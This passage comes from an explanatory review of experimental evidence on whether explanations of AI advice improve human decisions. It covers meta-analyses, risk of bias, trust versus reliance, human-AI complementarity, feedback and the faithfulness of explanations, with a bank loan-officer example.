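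Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated 17 of the 33 studies as having a low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four as having a high risk. Common problems included unclear methods of random assignment and the removal of participants after assignment. The effect of adding explanations to AI advice was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and only 0.05 in the low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). For the loan officers, an effect of 0.05 would mean half a decision per 100. The interval for the low-risk studies ends at 0.14, so a small average benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

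No type of explanation did significantly better than another. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first was significantly above zero, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). A bank therefore has no good reason to expect better decisions from its loan officers just because it chose one type over another. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more.

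Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similar average in an earlier study, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which pooled only nine articles. Adding explanations to AI advice had an average effect of 0.07, which was not statistically significant. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74, or from about six fewer correct decisions per 100 to seven more. For a bank considering explanations for one particular system, this range is more useful than the average.

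The two meta-analyses also separate advice from explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues count the AI's confidence score as a form of explanation, while Haag's comparison group of people with "AI advice alone" includes some who saw such a score. A confidence score can already show users which answers to doubt, as in the experiments with beer reviews, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

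Haag's results are more consistent than the wide prediction interval might suggest, because a few unusual experiments account for much of the disagreement. I² for the effect of adding explanations to AI advice was 50%, but removing five unusual results reduced it to 15% and left the average at 0.10. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with a small effect.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

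A study can find a large effect of explanations if it measures trust, but almost none if it measures decisions. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports mean trust of 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 without any. That difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly nine times Haag's average effect on accuracy. Each participant tried every version, which makes the differences easy to notice.

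Studies rarely measure reliance, which would connect users' trust to how well they do the task. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and 23 that measured task performance, but only two that measured reliance.

Trust also does not reliably show how well people rely on an AI. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right but less likely to keep their own correct answer when it was wrong, and that these two effects cancelled out.

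The medical imaging studies show a similar split. Only six of them tested safety directly, for example by including cases with deliberately incorrect AI output. Explanations improved safety in two of the six and reduced it in two others. In one study, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where its output was deliberately incorrect.

Ud Din and colleagues also report better decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but this count overstates how much explanations help. One of their examples is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

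Clinicians may also ignore an AI's advice altogether, in which case explaining it can't improve their decisions. In the only study in the review that tested a system live, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate AI's predictions with heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

### How good the AI was compared with its users

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

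The relative skill of people and AI mattered far more. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
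| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The people who identified birds could probably recognise many of the AI's mistakes, while those who judged hotel reviews did little better than guessing when they worked without it.

The choice of task can therefore decide what an experiment finds. As in the worked example, an explanation that merely persuades users to follow the AI improves their scores if the AI is much better at the task than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues averaged results from such tasks with results from tasks where people were better. For their comparison of people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone, I², the share of variation in results due to differences between studies rather than chance, was 97.7%.

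### Whether users could check the answers

Participants can't learn to recognise when an AI is wrong if nobody tells them the right answer. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten included a version with such feedback. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

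| What participants got | Results pooled | People with AI, against the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback was not clearly linked to better results. Berger and colleagues therefore think explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. The idea is promising, but the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time.

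Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one. The average of 0.09 is therefore weak evidence of how well explanations train users.

A loan officer who uses the same system for years has more time to learn than a participant with 30 cases, but gets poor feedback. Loans take months or years to go bad, and the bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the officer can learn that some high scores were too high but not that some low scores were too low. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder. The applicant, who may see only one decision, has almost no chance to learn.

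Some of the clearest benefits from explanations came in tasks where users could check an answer without feedback, such as the mazes and the law school questions. Averaging these with tasks where users have nothing to check an answer against will understate the benefit for the checkable tasks and overstate it for the others.

### Whether the explanations were faithful

Results may also conflict because some explanations represent the model less faithfully than others, and an unfaithful explanation could hide a fault the user needs to see. The pooled studies can't show how much faithfulness matters. Haag could not analyse the validity of the explanations or the accuracy of the AI's predictions, because most studies did not report them or they varied too little.

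Single experiments suggest that being faithful to the model is not enough for an explanation to help people. The formula for apartment prices was perfectly faithful but did not help people reject the model's worst prediction. The highlighted path helped people in the large mazes, even though the AI was simulated and the path had no model to be faithful to.

Many experiments use explanations that researchers wrote or designed for the study. These may be clearer than those from SHAP or a chatbot, or more persuasive when the answer is wrong. Researchers could test the effect of faithfulness directly by giving two groups the same AI advice, one with a faithful explanation and the other with an equally fluent but unfaithful one, then counting how many wrong answers each group followed.

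### Model cards and data provenance statements

The average effects on decisions come from experiments with explanations, so they should not be applied to model cards or data provenance statements. Experiments on these documents would be hard to pool because they make different comparisons. Anik and Bunt compared descriptions of balanced and flawed data, Ashoori and Weisz compared a promise of information with a refusal, and Bogucka and colleagues compared a short card with a long report. An average of the three would not answer any clear question. A useful meta-analysis would need several experiments that compare the same kind of document with no document and record how often users follow the system when it is wrong.
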